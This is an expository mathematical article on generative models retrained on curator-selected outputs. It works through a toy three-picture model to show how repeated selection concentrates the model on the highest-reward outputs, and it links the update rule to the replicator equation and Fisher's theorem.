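# Convergence of generative models retrained on reward-selected outputs to the selector's preferences

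## The retraining loop and the ideas needed to analyse it

A self-consuming loop is the repeated training of a generative model, such as an image generator or a language model, on data that earlier versions of the same model produced. The loop often includes a selection step, in which the model generates several candidates, a person or program (the curator) picks the preferred one, and the next version of the model trains on the picks. The curator's preferences reach the next model only through this data, since training uses neither the curator's ratings nor the rejected candidates.

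*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) formalises this loop mathematically and proves that, under idealised assumptions, it concentrates the model on the outputs its curator rates highest. People who build a dataset from popular AI outputs and train a model on it are optimising for popularity, whether or not they intend to.

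### Where selected data comes from

The motivating example is the image generator Midjourney. A user types a text prompt into a public channel on the chat platform Discord, receives four images, and requests a larger version of the one they like best, a step called upscaling. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *JourneyDB*, downloaded 4,692,751 public image-prompt pairs from this channel. Ferbach and colleagues treat every image in that dataset as upscaled, and therefore as one a user chose over three others. McCormack, Llano Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) published a similar collection of more than 500,000 Midjourney prompts, with a separate file for prompts whose images users chose to upscale.

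It is less certain whether Midjourney itself trains new versions on the images its users choose to upscale. Sun and colleagues built their dataset to test how well models understand generated images, and had no part in training Midjourney's next version. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), a disclosure required by Californian law, lists data from its users, synthetic data, and human ratings and preferences among the company's training material, but does not list upscaling choices. Each step of the loop therefore has a real counterpart, but it is an assumption that the steps connect to form a complete loop.

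The curator can also be a program. The LAION-Aesthetics image collections contain generated pictures chosen by a reward model trained on human ratings to predict how much people like an image. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the raters were a narrow group, mostly from Western, educated and rich countries. In their own experiments an ordinary image classifier chooses the pictures, and a language model that judges answers could also act as the curator. The mathematics is the same in all these cases because it depends only on the probability that the curator picks one candidate over the others.

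### Models, training and choice

In the proofs, a generative model is a probability distribution p over possible outputs, where p(x) is the probability that the model produces x on a single draw. For example, a toy model with three possible pictures, A, B and C, might produce them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A real image generator has far more possible outputs and a different distribution for every prompt, but the same description applies when the prompt is fixed. The initial model is p₀, and pₜ is the model after t rounds of retraining.

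Training by maximum likelihood means choosing the model that gives the training examples the highest average log-probability. If seven of ten training pictures are A and three are B, the quantity to maximise is 0.7 log p(A) + 0.3 log p(B), and it peaks at p(A) = 0.7. The best fit reproduces the frequencies in the data. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

The reward r(x) is a number that expresses how much the curator likes output x. Let the rewards of A, B and C be 0, 0.69 and 1.39. These are the logarithms of 1, 2 and 4, so exp r(x) takes the values 1, 2 and 4. When the curator compares two candidates, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of choosing x over y as

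exp r(x) / (exp r(x) + exp r(y)).

Between C and A, the curator picks C with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The Luce choice rule extends this to a pool of K candidates drawn independently from the current model. The curator picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp r. If the pool is A, A, B and C, the values of exp r are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the curator picks C half the time, B a quarter of the time, and each copy of A an eighth of the time.

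The curator in this theory regularly picks something other than the best candidate. How often depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards double, the four values become 1, 1, 4 and 16, and the share of C rises from 50 to about 73 per cent. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, since the constant cancels from the fraction. The choice rule assumes that the curator's tastes fit on a single scale, so, as Ferbach and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The basic theory also keeps the reward fixed from round to round. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, reasoning that exposure to a model's outputs changes what people like.

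### Distances between models, and fixed points

To say that a sequence of models converges, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The proofs mostly use the KL divergence, KL(p||q), which is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) when x comes from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose p gives two outputs probability 0.5 each, while q gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

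KL(p||q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51,

whereas KL(q||p) ≈ 0.37. The order matters, and most of all where one distribution rules something out: KL(p||q) is infinite if p can produce an output to which q gives probability zero.

Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, and it lies between 0 and 1. For the same pair it is 0.4, because the first output has probability 0.5 under p and 0.9 under q, and no event has a larger difference.

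A fixed point is a distribution that a round of selection and retraining leaves unchanged. If the toy model produced only A, every pool would contain only A, and so would the next training set. "Always A" is therefore a fixed point, even though A is the picture the curator likes least. But the loop does not return to it after a disturbance. If the model had even a small probability of producing C, selection would make C more common in the next round.

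### The exact-retraining assumption

Let q be the distribution of the outputs that the curator selects from the pools. The next model pₜ₊₁ is whichever distribution p maximises the average of log p(x) when x comes from q. One can split that average into two parts:

average of log p(x) = average of log q(x) − KL(q||p).

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when p equals q. The best possible next model is therefore q, and a round of retraining amounts to replacing the old distribution with the distribution of the curator's picks.

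This conclusion requires unlimited data, so that the training set reflects q without sampling error, as well as a family of models flexible enough to include q and an optimiser that finds the maximum. Ferbach and colleagues call this having a perfect learning model and assume it in all their theorems about selected data. Later theory has largely kept this assumption. For example, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) also analyses retraining using whole distributions rather than finite training sets.

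No actual training run meets these conditions. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, separate the error due to finite samples from the error due to a model family too limited to match the data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error for diffusion models, the image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. It finds that one of the four alone is enough to pull the model further from the real data with each round.

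The assumption of exact retraining isolates the effect of selection. Without the curator, the training data would have distribution pₜ, so the next model would equal the current one. Any change in the idealised loop must therefore come from the curator.

### What was known about loops without selection

By the same reasoning, anything that goes wrong in a loop without a curator is due to error. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of training data. Models trained only on synthetic images degraded. Reusing a fixed set of real images in every round delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Quality held up when every round included enough fresh real images. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) also documented the decline in fully synthetic loops.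 This decline is usually called model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the degradation of generative models as successive generations train on more and more AI-generated data.

Bertrand and colleagues work out in full a case that shows the mechanism. They fit a bell curve to some data, draw n numbers from it, fit a new curve to those numbers, and repeat. Each sample is by chance a little wider or narrower than the curve it came from, and the next curve reproduces that error. The errors compound so that the expected standard deviation is multiplied by a constant factor below 1 each round and tends to zero. In one dimension the factor is about 0.973 for n = 10 and 0.9975 for n = 100. After a hundred rounds, on average, 6 per cent of the original spread remains with the smaller sample and 78 per cent with the larger. As n grows the factor approaches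 1, consistent with the observation that an exact loop without selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

Real data can stabilise such a loop. The reference share α is the fraction of each round's training data that comes from a fixed reference distribution, such as real photographs. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the loop stays near the best available fit to the real data if the initial model is already close to that fit and α is above two-thirds. Ferbach and colleagues extended the result to any positive α, provided that the model family can approximate the real distribution closely enough. A smaller α requires a closer approximation. When Bertrand and colleagues ran the loop on photographs of faces, an even mix of real and synthetic images gave about the same quality as real images alone.

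Another remedy is to keep old data instead of replacing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulates alongside the original real data. In its survey of this work, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that accumulation protects a model only under certain regularity conditions. In *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues call the exact minimum proportion of human data an open question and argue that an earlier bound can become vacuous when the number of dimensions is very high.

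### The question that selection added

All of this concerns unfiltered data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves human filtering to future work, and later evidence is mixed. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites research in which a verifier, a program that checks outputs, prevents collapse by selecting among them, while *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a result in which biased selection speeds up collapse. Studies of this kind measure how far a model strays from real data. Ferbach and colleagues instead asked what selection moves the model towards when retraining itself introduces no error.

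They conclude that, in a loop with no reference data, the model ends up producing only the top set, which contains the outputs whose reward is r*, the highest the initial model can produce. The toy model would eventually draw C every time. In the limit of very large pools, the same rounds also solve the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training a model to score well on a learned reward while keeping it close to its starting point.

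Ferbach and colleagues call this outcome "variance collapse", meaning that the variance of the reward vanishes, though the outputs can still vary. Suppose the toy model could also draw a fourth picture, D, which the curator likes exactly as much as C, and that C and D started out equally likely. The final model would draw each of them half the time, however little they resembled each other. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of a distribution of points in the plane and a reward that reaches its maximum on four separate discs. In the limit, every point earns the same reward, but the points still lie in four distant clusters.

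Variety therefore survives only among outputs the curator likes equally. If the curator prefers C even slightly to D, the loop will eventually drop D, and exact ties must be rare when a real model's outputs are selected by a finely graded score. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result of selection by a fixed reward as a narrow set of outputs that over-optimise it. A coarser curator, such as a filter that only accepts or rejects, would reward everything it accepts equally and so preserve the initial model's variety among the outputs it accepts.

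## What one round of selection does to the model

Exact retraining replaces the old model with the distribution of the curator's picks, so the next model's probability of an output x is the probability that the curator picks x from a pool of K candidates. The example throughout is the toy model with pictures A, B and C. Their exp r values are still 1, 2 and 4, but the model now starts with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the curator's favorite picture is also the rarest.

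### The update formula

Consider the first of the K places in the pool. It holds x with probability p(x). If it does, the curator picks it with probability exp r(x)/(exp r(x) + S), where S is the sum of exp r over the other K − 1 candidates. Since S varies from pool to pool, one averages over those other draws, which E[ ] denotes below. The same reasoning applies to every place, and the curator picks only one of them, so the total probability is K times the probability for the first place. The next model is

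pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) H(x), where H(x) = E[K exp r(x) / (exp r(x) + S)].

Ferbach and colleagues derived this formula, and the rest of the theory builds on it. H, the curation weight, is the factor by which one round of selection multiplies the probability of x.

With K = 2 there is only one rival, and S is its value of exp r. The rival of a candidate C is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and another C with probability 0.1, so

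H(C) = 0.6 × 8/5 + 0.3 × 8/6 + 0.1 × 8/8 = 1.46.

The same calculation gives H(A) = 0.84 and H(B) ≈ 1.167. After multiplication by the starting probabilities, the next model is (0.504, 0.350, 0.146).

The weight depends on the current model as well as the reward. B gains in this round because its rival is usually A. If the model instead produced A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the weight of B would be 0.83 and its share would shrink, even though its reward would be the same.

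### Three properties of the curation weight

The average of H under the current model is exactly one, so the new probabilities need no rescaling. This is because the curator picks one candidate from every pool, so the K choice probabilities in a pool sum to one, and each place has an average choice probability of 1/K. In the example, 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 1.167 + 0.1 × 1.46 = 1.

H also rises with reward. For any fixed S, the fraction exp r/(exp r + S) increases with r, so its average over S does too. Outputs with equal rewards have equal weights, so selection never changes their relative proportions.

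The fraction flattens as exp r grows, however, so a finite pool compresses differences in reward. The curator's exp r for C is four times that for A, but with K = 2 the weight of C is only 1.74 times the weight of A. Wei and colleagues proved a limit on this compression. If y has a reward lower than x by at least Δ, and R is the ratio of the largest exp r to the smallest, their result amounts to

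H(y)/H(x) ≤ 1 − (1 − exp(−Δ)) (K − 1)/(R + K − 1).

For A against C with K = 2, the upper bound on the ratio is 0.85, while the actual ratio is 0.58. As K grows, the bound falls towards exp(−Δ), which is 0.25 here. The ratio never falls below that value, so larger pools strengthen selection only up to a limit that depends on the rewards.

Finally, H lies strictly between 0 and K, because the fraction inside the average lies between 0 and 1. The curator can pick an output only if it appears among the K draws, which limits how much its share can grow. In the example, C appears in a pool of two with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so even a curator who always picked C when it appeared could raise its share only from 10 to 19 per cent.

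When users choose from four candidates, as on Midjourney, one round can make a picture at most four times as probable, however much users prefer it. A picture that starts with a probability of one in a million would have a probability of at most 26 per cent after nine rounds. Ferbach and colleagues therefore describe a small number of candidates, K, as a form of regularisation, meaning that it limits how far training can move a model.

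The cap also keeps the KL divergence from the new model to the old one below log K, or 1.39 for a pool of four, because that divergence is the average of log H under the new model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites proofs of a stricter limit for a curator who always takes the best candidate: log K − (K − 1)/K, or 0.64 for a pool of four. For the toy curator with K = 2, the divergence is about 0.02, much less than either limit allows.

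### The large-pool limit

The formula for H becomes much simpler when the pool is very large. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by K gives

H(x) = E[exp r(x) / (exp r(x)/K + S/K)].

As K grows, exp r(x)/K vanishes. S/K settles at the average of exp r under the current model, by the law of large numbers. In the large-pool limit the weight is therefore

H(x) = exp r(x) / E[exp r],

and a round of selection is an exponential tilt: it multiplies each probability by exp r and rescales the results to sum to one.

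The law of large numbers shows that the fraction settles near its limit in almost every pool, but rare pools with a very small S could still distort its average. Falahati and colleagues rule this out by assuming bounded rewards, which keep the fraction from exceeding the ratio of the largest exp r to the smallest. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* proves the same limit for unbounded rewards, provided that exp r and its reciprocal both have finite averages.

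In the example, exp r averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6, so the three weights are 0.625, 1.25 and 2.5, and the next model is (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). The table shows how the next model approaches this result as the pool grows, with the same starting model.

| Pool size K | A | B | C | Mean exp r after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.600 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.350 | 0.146 | 1.788 |
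| 4 | 0.442 | 0.371 | 0.187 | 1.932 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 0.376 | 0.222 | 2.042 |
| 100 | 0.378 | 0.375 | 0.247 | 2.117 |
| Large-pool limit | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 2.125 |

Nobody compares a hundred pictures to choose one, so it matters how far the limit is from a realistic pool. For bounded rewards and K of at least 3, Falahati and colleagues proved that the finite-pool weight differs from its limit by at most

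C₁ √(log K / K) + C₂/K.

The constants depend only on the smallest and largest values of exp r, so the same bound holds for every output and every model.

The proof divides the pools into typical and untypical ones. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of bounded random numbers is far from its expected value. In the example with K = 100, it guarantees that the average of exp r over the other 99 candidates is within 0.46 of 1.6 in at least 98 per cent of pools. In those pools the fraction is close to its limit, because a small change in the average changes the fraction only slightly. The remaining pools have little effect because they are rare and the fraction is bounded there too.

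The true error shrinks faster than this bound suggests. Between K = 10 and K = 100, the shortfall in C's share drops from 0.028 to 0.003, roughly a factor of ten, whereas √(log K / K) only halves. To see why, let D be the denominator exp r(x)/K + S/K and m its average. Then

1/D = 1/m − (D − m)/m² + (D − m)²/(m²D).

The middle term averages to zero because pools with a high S cancel pools with a low S. The last term is on the order of the variance of D, which shrinks like 1/K. For bounded rewards, the error in H is therefore of order 1/K.

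How large K must be in practice depends on how unequal the values of exp r are. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies the same choice rule as a way of picking a language model's answer, without any retraining. It proves that the KL divergence from the large-pool distribution to the finite-pool one is at most

log(1 + Var(exp r) / (K E[exp r]²)).

The pool is thus large enough once K is well above the variance of exp r divided by the square of its mean. That ratio is 0.33 in the example, so even four candidates come fairly close, with an actual divergence of 0.015 and a bound of 0.08.

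The more strongly the curator prefers the best outputs, the larger the pool must be for the large-pool formula to be accurate. If all rewards were five times as large, exp r would be 1, 32 and 1,024, and the ratio would rise to 7.3. The formula would predict that C's share rises from 10 to 91 per cent in one round. With four candidates, however, C appears in only 34 per cent of pools, so its share could not exceed that. The formula is least reliable when the best outputs are rare and the curator strongly prefers them, which is also when selection could improve the model most.

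### Why the average reward rises

After one round, the mean of exp r is the old average of exp r(x) H(x). Since H averages to one, the change in the mean is

E[exp r · H] − E[exp r] E[H] = Cov(exp r, H),

the covariance of exp r and H under the old model. To see that it cannot be negative, draw two outputs x and y independently from the old model. The covariance equals half the average of

(exp r(x) − exp r(y)) (H(x) − H(y)).

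H rises with reward, so the two brackets always have the same sign or are both zero. The mean of exp r therefore rises unless every output the model can produce has the same reward. In the example with K = 2, the mean rises from 1.6 to 1.788.

The argument applies to any quantity that increases with reward, including r itself, whose mean rises from 0.347 to 0.445 in the same round. It also applies to the probability of reaching any given standard, so the chance of a picture at least as good as B rises from 40 per cent to just under 50. Selection therefore shifts the whole distribution of rewards upwards, rather than raising the mean through a few excellent outputs while others get worse.

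### How much it rises

The covariance formula shows that the mean rises but gives no lower bound on the gain. Ferbach and colleagues provide one in their Lemma 2.2. Several inequality signs in their printed proof are reversed, but the result is correct and can be proved by considering a single pool.

Let w₁, …, wₖ be the values of exp r in the pool and T their sum. The curator picks candidate i with probability wᵢ/T, so the expected exp r of the pick is the sum of the squares wᵢ² divided by T. A random pick would have an expected value of T/K. The difference between the two is

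(sum of (wᵢ − wⱼ)² over all pairs) / (K T).

In the earlier pool of A, A, B and C, the values of exp r are 1, 1, 2 and 4. The squared differences add up to 24 and T is 8, so selection raises the expected exp r by 24/32 = 0.75. Direct calculation gives the same increase, from 2 for a random pick to 2.75 for the curator's pick.

Averaging over all pools requires a bound on T, which varies. No candidate has a reward above r*, so T is at most K exp r*, and replacing T with this larger number can only make the gain smaller. The expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, and the pool contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Together these give

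gain in mean exp r ≥ ((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp r) / exp r*.

In the example, the variance is 0.84 and exp r* is 4. The guaranteed gain is 0.105 for K = 2 and 0.158 for K = 4, while the actual gains are 0.188 and 0.332. The bound is loose because it is computed as if every pool were full of top-rated candidates, and it becomes more accurate as the model gets closer to producing only such candidates.

For a given K and r*, the guarantee depends only on the variance. A model whose outputs all please the curator about equally has little to gain, whether they are all good or all mediocre. The variance can rise in some rounds. With K = 2, it rises from 0.84 to 1.04 in the first round because C is still rare and selection makes it more common. The variance disappears only over many rounds, as the model converges on the top set.

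In the large-pool limit the gain has an exact value. Each probability is multiplied by exp r/E[exp r], so the new mean is the old average of (exp r)² divided by E[exp r]. Subtracting the old mean leaves

gain in mean exp r = Var(exp r) / E[exp r].

In the example, this gain is 0.84/1.6 = 0.525, which raises the mean from 1.6 to 2.125. A pool of two gives about 36 per cent of that gain, and a pool of four gives about 63 per cent.

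### The same equation in population genetics

Biologists use the same equation to describe natural selection. The discrete replicator equation, as Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, gives it, describes a population of several types that reproduce at different rates:

next share of a type = current share × fitness of the type / average fitness.

This equation is the large-pool update if the types are outputs, the shares are their probabilities and fitness is exp r. It also covers finite pools, because Harper allows a type's fitness to depend on the rest of the population. For a finite pool, H takes the place of fitness, and the average fitness is always one. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* credits the same convention to the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, who defined a gene variant's fitness as its new frequency divided by its old one.

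The best-known result about the equation also comes from Fisher. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, quotes his 1930 statement that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) derives a version for separate generations, in which average fitness grows by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which is exactly the large-pool gain.

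Baez works in continuous time, where mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, with no division by the mean. The retraining loop also fits this version if fitness is r instead of exp r. If each probability p(x) changes at the rate p(x)(r(x) − average r), then after one unit of time it has been multiplied by exp r(x) and rescaled, which is one large-pool round. During that time, the mean of r rises at a rate equal to the variance of r. In the example, the mean rises by 0.26 over the round, and the variance is 0.22 at the start and 0.29 at the end.

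The result assumes that the curator's rewards stay fixed, and the history of Fisher's theorem shows why this matters. Baez explains that the simple reading of the theorem, in which average fitness grows at a rate equal to its variance, holds only under restrictive conditions, such as fixed fitnesses. When fitnesses change, the growth of the average has a second part, which can be negative. Later interpreters concluded that Fisher had meant only the first part, the variance, and one of them, Warren Ewens, judged that this made the theorem much less substantial than Fisher had claimed. If exposure to the model changed the curator's rewards, as Wei and colleagues suppose, selection would still favour whatever the curator liked at the time, but the average reward could fall.

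*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) notes that the simplest replicator equation describes selection without mutation or any other source of new variation. The idealised loop also lacks new variation. An output with probability zero stays at zero however high its reward, because the update only multiplies existing probabilities. A real network fits its training data imperfectly and can produce outputs that its predecessor could not. These errors would act like mutations, but the theorem about average reward does not cover them.

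Harper also draws a parallel with Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The current model corresponds to the prior, exp r to the likelihood, and the next model to the posterior. In this sense, the curator's preferences act in a large-pool round as evidence about which outputs the model should produce.

### Raters who are noisy or disagree

So far the curator has had a single, stable reward for each output. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* adds a random term ε to the reward, to represent both differences between raters and the inconsistency of any one of them. Each candidate in the pool receives its own independent draw of ε, and the curator picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(r + ε). In the large-pool limit, this replaces exp r with the average utility

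Q(x) = exp r(x) · E[exp ε(x)],

and the curation weight becomes Q(x)/E[Q]. The gain in average utility per round is then Var(Q)/E[Q].

If ε has the same distribution for every output, Q is a constant multiple of exp r. The constant cancels, so noise has no effect in the large-pool limit. In a small pool, noise makes the curator less discriminating. Suppose each candidate's exp r is multiplied by either 3 or 1/3, with equal probability. The curator then picks C over A about 72 per cent of the time instead of 80. The mean still rises because the weight still increases with reward, but it rises by less.

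Noise that differs between outputs can change their ranking, because Q averages exp(r + ε) and not r + ε. Suppose raters agree about A and C but are split over B: half value it at exp r = 8 and half at 0.5. B's average r is still log 2, as before, but its average utility is 4.25, which is higher than C's 4. B would grow faster than C despite its lower average reward, so an output that some raters love and others dislike can beat one that everyone likes fairly well.

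This result assumes a separate draw of ε for each candidate, as if a different person scored each picture. On Midjourney, one user judges all four pictures. When one rater judges the whole pool, as in the two-reward model of Falahati and colleagues, the weights must be calculated for each kind of rater and then averaged. With the same split over B, the large-pool weights become 1.39 for B and 2.33 for C, so C is ahead again. Q is therefore a good summary of a crowd whose members each score single outputs, but it can mislead when each person chooses among several.

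The paper's proof that average utility rises is also narrower for finite pools. It assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every output, while the large-pool proof allows any pattern of noise that keeps the averages finite.

### One update for each prompt

The derivation applies to each prompt separately if p(x) is the probability of x given the prompt and all K candidates are drawn for that prompt. The reward can then depend on both the prompt and the output. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses the formula this way, where p is a language model's distribution over whole responses to a given prompt.

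Since the average of H is one for every prompt, selection moves probability only between answers to the same prompt. If the curator makes one pick per pool and every pick enters the training set, the mix of prompts in the data also stays the same. By contrast, a filter that scores a whole collection at once compares pictures of sunsets with pictures of car parks, and if it scores sunsets higher, the next training set will contain more of them.

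Treating prompts separately also assumes that retraining is exact. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on the outputs selected for one prompt also changes its outputs for others. If users consistently choose brighter landscapes, the next model's portraits may become brighter too, even though no one selected for brightness in portraits.

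## Why repeated selection ends at the highest-rated outputs

Each round of selection raises the mean of exp r by an amount that depends on the variance of exp r. The sequence below shows repeated rounds for the toy model in the large-pool limit, where each round multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 1, 2 and 4 respectively, then rescales them so they sum to 1.

| Round | A | B | C | Mean exp r | Var(exp r) | KL to the final model |
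|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.600 | 0.84 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 2.125 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.353 | 0.471 | 2.765 | 1.47 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.255 | 0.681 | 3.298 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.155 | 0.826 | 3.632 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.085 | 0.909 | 3.813 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 3.994 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

C starts as the rarest picture but makes up 99.7 per cent of the output after ten rounds. B's share rises in the first round and falls once A is no longer common. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions on the reward, loops with any pool size of two or more end the same way.

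### What the theorem requires

The proof keeps the idealised setting, in which retraining is exact, the training data consists only of the curator's picks, and the reward never changes. It also requires a number r* that the rewards of the initial model's outputs never exceed, and the initial model must have a positive probability of producing outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to r*. If the rewards have an upper bound, the smallest such bound satisfies both parts of this condition. Ferbach and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for images, since pixel values lie in a fixed range and a continuous reward on such a range has a maximum.

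If the reward has no upper bound, the loop may never converge. Suppose the outputs initially follow a standard normal distribution and the reward of x is x. In the large-pool limit, each round multiplies the density by exp(x), which shifts the distribution one unit to the right. The mean reward then rises by 1 every round forever, and the variance of the reward stays at 1.

Convergence in KL divergence also requires the initial model to give positive probability to the top set, the outputs whose reward is exactly r*. This holds automatically when there are finitely many possible outputs, such as images with a fixed number of pixels and colours or texts of limited length. It can fail when outputs vary continuously, because a single best point then has probability zero. Ferbach and colleagues had to allow for this in an experiment with points in the plane. They rewarded closeness to the centre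 of one cluster, but kept the reward constant within a distance of 1 from that centre, so that the top set was a disc and retraining would not shrink the distribution to a point.

### The mean reward reaches its maximum

The proof begins with the outputs near the top. Call an output near-top if its exp r is within some small η of exp r*. Suppose k of the K candidates in a pool are near-top. A random pick would be near-top with probability k/K. The curator's pick is near-top with probability

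k μ₁ / (k μ₁ + (K − k) μ₂),

where μ₁ is the average exp r of the near-top candidates and μ₂ that of the others. Since μ₁ is the larger, this probability is at least k/K. The share of near-top outputs therefore never falls. If it starts at δ, it is at least δ in every later round.

Now suppose that the mean of exp r is still more than 2η below exp r*. Every near-top output then lies at least η above the mean, so the variance is at least η²δ. By Lemma 2.2, the lower bound on the gain from one round, the mean must rise by at least

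((K − 1)/K) · η²δ / exp r*.

This amount is the same in every round. The mean can never exceed exp r*, so it can make only finitely many steps of that size before it comes within 2η of the maximum. Since η can be as small as one likes, the mean of exp r converges to exp r*. (The printed proof uses the same tolerance for r and for exp r. That is valid if one first shifts all rewards so that r* is zero, which changes none of the curator's choices.)

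The argument establishes the limit but gives only a loose bound on the speed of convergence. In the toy model with K = 2 and η = 0.5, only C is near-top, so δ is 0.1 and each round is guaranteed to raise the mean by only 0.003 while it is below 3. At that rate the mean could take 448 rounds to rise from 1.6 to 3, but it actually takes six.

As the mean of exp r approaches its maximum, exp r*, poor outputs become rare. No output has a value above exp r*, so a few excellent outputs cannot compensate for many poor ones. If the mean is s below the maximum, the probability that an output is η or more below it is at most s/η. After ten large-pool rounds, the toy model's mean is 0.006 below its maximum of 4, so the probability of drawing a picture that is 1 or more below the maximum is at most 0.6 per cent. The actual probability is 0.3 per cent.

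### The variance vanishes, but it can rise first

Lemma 2.2 can also be read in the other direction. It limits the variance in any round to exp r* · K/(K − 1) times that round's gain. Adding up all the rounds, the gains cannot total more than the distance from the initial mean to exp r*, so

sum of all variances ≤ (K/(K − 1)) · exp r* · (exp r* − initial mean of exp r).

The variance of exp r is never negative, and its sum over all rounds is finite, so it must tend to zero. In the toy model, the bound on this sum is 9.6 in the large-pool limit, and the actual sum is about 6.2. The bound also limits how long the rewards can stay spread out, since the variance can exceed 1 in at most nine rounds, and it does so in three.

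The variance can rise for several rounds before it vanishes. In the table, it rises from 0.84 to 1.36 and 1.47 while C is still becoming common, then drops to 1.10. With pools of two, the variance rises and falls more slowly, peaking at about 1.41 after the fourth round.

The variance can rise much more when the best output is very rare. Suppose a model produces a picture with exp r = 4 once in a million draws, and all its other pictures have exp r = 1. The initial variance is 0.000009, and the mean hardly moves for several rounds, so the loop appears to have converged. But each large-pool round multiplies the odds of the better picture by four. After ten rounds it makes up about half of the output, and the variance is almost exactly 2.25, the highest possible value for these two rewards. A flat average reward over a few rounds is therefore weak evidence that a loop has converged.

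### Fixed points hold a single reward level

The model in this example starts very close to a fixed point, "only pictures with exp r = 1", and takes a long time to leave it. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a distribution is a fixed point exactly when all the outputs it can produce have the same reward. If the rewards are all equal, the curator chooses at random and the distribution stays the same. If two reward levels both have positive probability, some pools contain both. In those pools, the curator's expected exp r is higher than that of a random pick, and it is not lower in any other pool, so the mean of exp r rises and the distribution changes. Wei and colleagues prove the same result more briefly for finite lists of outputs. At a fixed point, every output with positive probability has a curation weight of 1, and since the weight strictly increases with reward, equal weights mean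 equal rewards.

Besides "always A", the toy model has the fixed points "always B" and "always C". Only "always C" is stable when the model starts to draw one of the other two pictures occasionally. If a model that always drew B began to draw C one time in a thousand, selecting from pools of two would multiply C's share by about 1.33 in the next round, and selecting from very large pools would double it.

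But if the curator likes C and a fourth picture, D, equally, every mixture of the two is a fixed point, so a change in the mixture from 50:50 to 51:49 would neither grow nor fade.

### Convergence to the initial model restricted to the top set

The initial model determines which of these mixtures the loop approaches. Let Tₜ be the probability that the model gives to the top set after t rounds. The curation weight of an output depends only on its reward, so all members of the top set share the same weight, hₜ, in each round and keep their relative proportions. The candidate for the limit is therefore

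p*(x) = p₀(x)/T₀ for x in the top set, and 0 elsewhere.

This is the initial model restricted to the top set and rescaled. On the top set, pₜ(x) always equals Tₜ p*(x), so the ratio p*(x)/pₜ(x) is 1/Tₜ for every output that p* can produce. Averaging its logarithm gives

KL(p*||pₜ) = −log Tₜ.

Ferbach and colleagues state in Theorem 2.1 that this divergence tends to zero, or equivalently that Tₜ tends to 1. In the toy model, T is C's share, and the last column of the table gives the negative logarithm of that share.

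Convergence of the mean reward is not quite enough to prove this. If the rewards include r* − 0.1, r* − 0.01, r* − 0.001 and so on, there is no second-best level, and the model might pile up probability just below the top set without ever reaching it. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* rules this out with a short argument. Each round multiplies the top set's probability by hₜ, so

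Tₜ = T₀ · h₀ · h₁ · … · hₜ₋₁ ≤ 1,

and the product of the weights can never exceed 1/T₀. No output has a larger weight than the members of the top set. Hence no output ever becomes more than 1/T₀ times as probable as it was at the start.

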